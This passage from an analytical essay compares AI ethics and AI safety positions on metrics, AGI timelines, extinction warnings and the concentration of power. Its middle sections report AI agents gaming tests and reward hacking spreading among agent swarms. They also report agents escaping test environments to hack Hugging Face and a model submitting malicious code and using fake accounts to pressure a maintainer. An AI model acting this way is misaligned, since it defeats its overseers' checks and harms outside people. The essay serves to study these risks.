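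Thomas's center had no safety organization as a partner, but the citations show that she knew some of the safety literature and found it useful. It isn't clear from them whether she accepted Ord's conclusion. The paper is about existing institutions and makes no argument about AGI or extinction.

Social media was a favorite example for both Russell and Thomas. Russell called it "just a foretaste" of what a more intelligent system could do with the wrong objective. He claimed that algorithms that maximize clicks learn to make users' political views more extreme, because extreme users are easier to predict. This goes further than Thomas's account because it requires the system to learn to change people's preferences. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, called the claim "pretty bold and surprising" and questioned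 the evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell wrote more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization. The later YouTube studies do not support his account any more than hers.

The two sides differ more in their remedies than in their diagnoses. Thomas and Uminsky recommended using several metrics at once, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects, preferably starting when designers choose the metrics. On the invented site, a satisfaction survey or a few interviews would expose the problem quickly. These remedies work when people can see a failure and have the power to correct it, but they would be less useful against a system that hid what it was doing.

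Russell and Taylor wanted to change what the machine optimizes, or how hard it optimizes. That could help even when nobody is watching, but it doesn't settle whose wishes the machine should follow. A recommender that deferred perfectly to a company interested only in advertising revenue would still promote the cliffhangers. Russell acknowledged that the objectives belong to eight billion different people. Thomas and Uminsky wanted the people most affected to have a say.

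### AI agents that game their tasks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said in 2022 that the models it studied were too weak to manipulate their proxies deliberately, but that future systems might. By 2026, researchers were regularly catching AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, gaming their tests.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that Gray Swan ran each variant of its 25 scenarios five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

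The wide range suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem. But a published ranking gives them a new target, and a model could learn to pass the test without becoming more trustworthy. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. Cheating is also hard to detect. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) noted that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and planted loopholes in coding tasks so that software could detect when an agent used one.

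In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether cheating increases with capability. Every model tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, but more capable models did not cheat more often. Ord's argument was about how much damage a flawed goal can do, so this result counts only against a simpler version in which misbehavior becomes more common as systems improve. AISI likewise warned that the same rate of cheating could become more harmful and harder to detect. When it accidentally gave one model an impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing infrastructure. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

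Other experiments studied groups of agents, so their evidence is closer to Thomas and Uminsky's interest in whole systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32 percent of those that had not seen one.

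Cheating has also harmed outsiders. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA also described an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. These findings support Ord's claim that a flawed objective can lead a capable system to break out of its limits. They are weaker evidence for his claim that such a system would resist being shut down, since the agents in the Hugging Face case were pursuing a test score.

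## Where the positions part, and the evidence on each point

Before CADE opened, some researchers were already calling the split between the two communities a mistake. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) described "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted to focus on the radically transformative AI that might come later. Many futurists started from the principle that all lives count equally. Because far more people may live in the future than are alive now, they concluded that the most important events are those that could change the whole future. Baum found it ironic that futurists tended to treat racial bias as a minor issue, since opposition to it also starts from equality.

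Baum proposed dividing people instead into those who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who cared about society could then work together on changing researchers' norms, on techniques that make any AI system more beneficial, and on policy. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also called the divide a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between the two sets of concerns. These proposals work best where one measure serves both groups. Where the groups want different measures, it helps to know what they disagree about.

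### Four dimensions in place of two labels

Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone found that writers who used "near-term" and "long-term" conflated four separate choices about what to work on. They did not discuss Thomas, but her statements give a fair idea of where she stood on each.

| Dimension | The choice | Thomas's stated views |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems, or much more advanced ones | Current systems, including very simple ones. In 2017 she considered AGI a very long-term goal. |
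| Impacts | Immediate effects on society, or effects much further in the future | Mostly immediate, but in 2019 she warned that biases built into products might affect people for ages. |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems, or speculative ones | Well-understood. She chose course topics that were already causing harm. |
| Extremity | Problems of every size, or especially large ones | Every size, from one woman's lost home care to genocide in Myanmar. |

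"Near-term" therefore describes Thomas's position well on capabilities and certainty, but less well on impacts. She worries about lasting bias, which is a long-run effect of current systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone considered the long-run effects of current systems neglected and had chosen to research them.

The four dimensions describe what people work on, but people can do the same work for different reasons. Someone who believes society should help the worst-off first will probably work on social justice whatever the forecasts for AI. Someone else may do the same work only because advanced AI seems far away, and would have reason to reconsider if it came closer. Thomas gave both kinds of reason. She wanted the people most affected by a system to have a say in it, and she thought AGI was remote.

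*Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) identifies the likelihood of out-of-control AI as arguably the main disagreement between the communities. Safety researchers generally think developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. That likelihood affects how urgent the problem is, how much funding it deserves and which laws are proportionate.

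### Timing and the behavior of current systems

Forecasts have changed greatly since Thomas's 2017 post. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That level of ability would more than meet the usual definition of AGI.

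Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a report from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November 2026 was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

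The forecast could be wrong, since it relies so heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The AI Futures Project's dates also change quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Still, the slowest of the simple methods in the November forecast, which extrapolates from staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, gives mid-2028. Even an error of several years would leave AGI much closer than Thomas assumed.

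This overturns the premise that AGI is too distant to deserve serious money now, but not her complaint about the balance of spending. In one respect it strengthens that complaint, because if AI can soon do all white-collar work, the unemployment and inequality she wanted funders to address become more urgent.

The timing of superhuman AI does not settle whether it will be dangerous. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that it was no threat because few experts in a survey expected it soon. As Prunkl and Whittlestone recount, Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume superintelligence was imminent. By the same logic, showing that such systems will be dangerous takes evidence about how they behave, not just an early arrival date.

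Some of the evidence came from a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

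One possible explanation is that the model believed everyone involved was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The study found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

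Like the Hugging Face break-in, the incident supports part of Ord's argument but not his claim about resisting shutdown. In this case the model also tried to manipulate a person who was blocking it, though nobody had told it to. People also made the choices that put the maintainer at risk. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, and says that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

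On Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, this was a current system with an immediate, well-documented effect on a small number of people. A researcher could accurately have described it as a present-day accountability problem or as an early failure of control.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Thomas complained in 2019 that present-day harms got too little attention. In 2023, when warnings about extinction became common in the news, critics went further and argued that such warnings distract people from those harms. Deborah Raji, who had opened CADE's seminar series, was one of these critics.

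Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. All participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. Depending on the experiment, they rated whether AI could cause the outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

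The extinction headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harms rose too, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. People in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

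One result, from the second experiment, pointed toward distraction. The extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. This effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its findings, which are that the headlines did not consistently reduce concern. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a stronger claim, using the study to declare that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

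The experiments cannot support a conclusion that broad, because they measured concern, which is not limited in the way money and time are. A participant can rate both dangers 8 out of 10, but a foundation with $10 million cannot give $8 million to each, and a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings. Funders and lawmakers also respond to staff, lobbyists and friends as well as to public opinion, and reading a few headlines once does not closely reproduce that kind of influence.

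Most of the more direct evidence from 2023 counts against the claim that warnings of extinction distracted people from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organizations were about as common, or more common, after the spring's wave of extinction coverage as before it. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The main counterexample is the British government's AI Safety Summit that month, where three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk and one was on democracy, rights and fairness. None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT had made AI of every kind more newsworthy, so attention to present harms might otherwise have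 grown faster.

The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argues that the distraction is real and happens among people with money and influence. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, point to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. They also report that a fellowship funded by the foundation placed an adviser in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

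These examples show influence, but they don't show that anyone diverted resources from present-day harms. Open Philanthropy might otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated to AI. CADE's funder did not list existential risk among its causes, so there is no sign that the center lost money to that cause. The Senate example would be stronger with evidence of what Heinrich's office neglected as a result. A proper test would follow the same funders and committees over several years and record what they stopped doing as they took up extinction risk.

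Loi and colleagues also object to the reasoning behind the priority. If a philosopher counts nearly endless future generations, even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs any present injustice, and the 1 percent is only somebody's guess. This is a serious objection to longtermism, but it applies less to a danger that forecasters expect within a few years. People alive today would be among the victims, so nobody needs to count future generations to care about it. The probabilities are still guesses, however, and nobody can divide a budget precisely using a range as wide as 35 to 65 percent.

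Warnings about extinction may not be the best way to win support for controlling AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have failed to produce sustained public mobilization, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, safety advocates have a practical reason to talk about the harms that ethics researchers study.

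### Concentration of power and the dispute over licensing

In 2023 fast.ai published two articles that connected extinction warnings to corporate power. Thomas wrote neither, but her co-founder Jeremy Howard worked on both. In May, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* in response to a public statement by AI scientists and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They argued that people using AI will be able to cause any given harm well before an AI system can cause it alone. They thought the greatest danger came from those who control the technology, and that the executives who had signed the statement were proposing rules that would cement their own power.

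This case also depended partly on timing. Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was still some way off. They added that if the signatories feared existing systems or their immediate successors, the companies should shut down their data centers at once. Lifland and colleagues do fear the immediate successors, and they have called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The 2023 critics and the 2026 forecasters reason in much the same way here, but they start from different timelines.

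In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published in July, Howard (2023) attacked proposals to license the development of powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on safety would therefore have to deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Companies would keep full access, which is far more useful, and could extend their lead by using their models to build better ones. Everyone else who wanted power would try to steal the models or gain influence over the companies and the licensing board. Howard feared that the winners could become more powerful than any state.

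He preferred releasing models openly, holding people liable for harmful uses, and requiring disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He was concerned with access to the most powerful models, whereas Thomas had mostly written about automated decisions.

Howard's argument has two weak points. First, he wrote that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity" because a model does nothing until someone uses it, but the 2026 incident happened during a test, before any customer was involved. Howard could reply that a test is a kind of use, but then rules about use would have to cover work inside the laboratories, which is much closer to what he opposed. Second, a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after openly releasing a model cannot recall it, because people can easily copy the model, as Howard himself stressed.

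By 2025 some safety researchers were treating concentrated power as a catastrophic risk in itself. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's labor and cooperation, and AI could remove that need. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a faster route to concentrated power. Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse, but AI systems loyal to one leader would not refuse. This argument resembles Thomas's point about the stores that all used the same hiring test.

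The dispute over remedies continued in November 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for the leading AI companies. These companies would have to assess risks, undergo outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the same charge Howard had made against licensing.

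The charge deserves attention because an established company can usually afford compliance more easily than a new competitor. But on-site evaluators and a government veto would also restrain Anthropic. Whether such a law would spread or concentrate power depends on details such as who appoints the evaluators, whether they can publish their findings, and how small a developer must be to be exempt.

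Many people in both communities now agree that it is dangerous for a few companies to control highly capable AI. They disagree most sharply about secrecy. Lifland and colleagues worry that China could steal the methods for building a superhuman AI researcher, or the finished model, which is a reason to guard both more closely. Howard wanted everyone to have access to such models. Baum's hope that a single policy could serve both sides is realistic for outside audits, but not for releasing models, because a model can't be both published and kept secret.

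AlgorithmWatch favors remedies such as assessing how a system affects people's rights and giving the communities it affects a voice. Those would have helped Tammy Dobbs more than anything in Amodei's outline, which covers the training and testing of frontier models, not welfare software. But the same remedies would do little about a model that attacks outsiders while its developer is still testing it.
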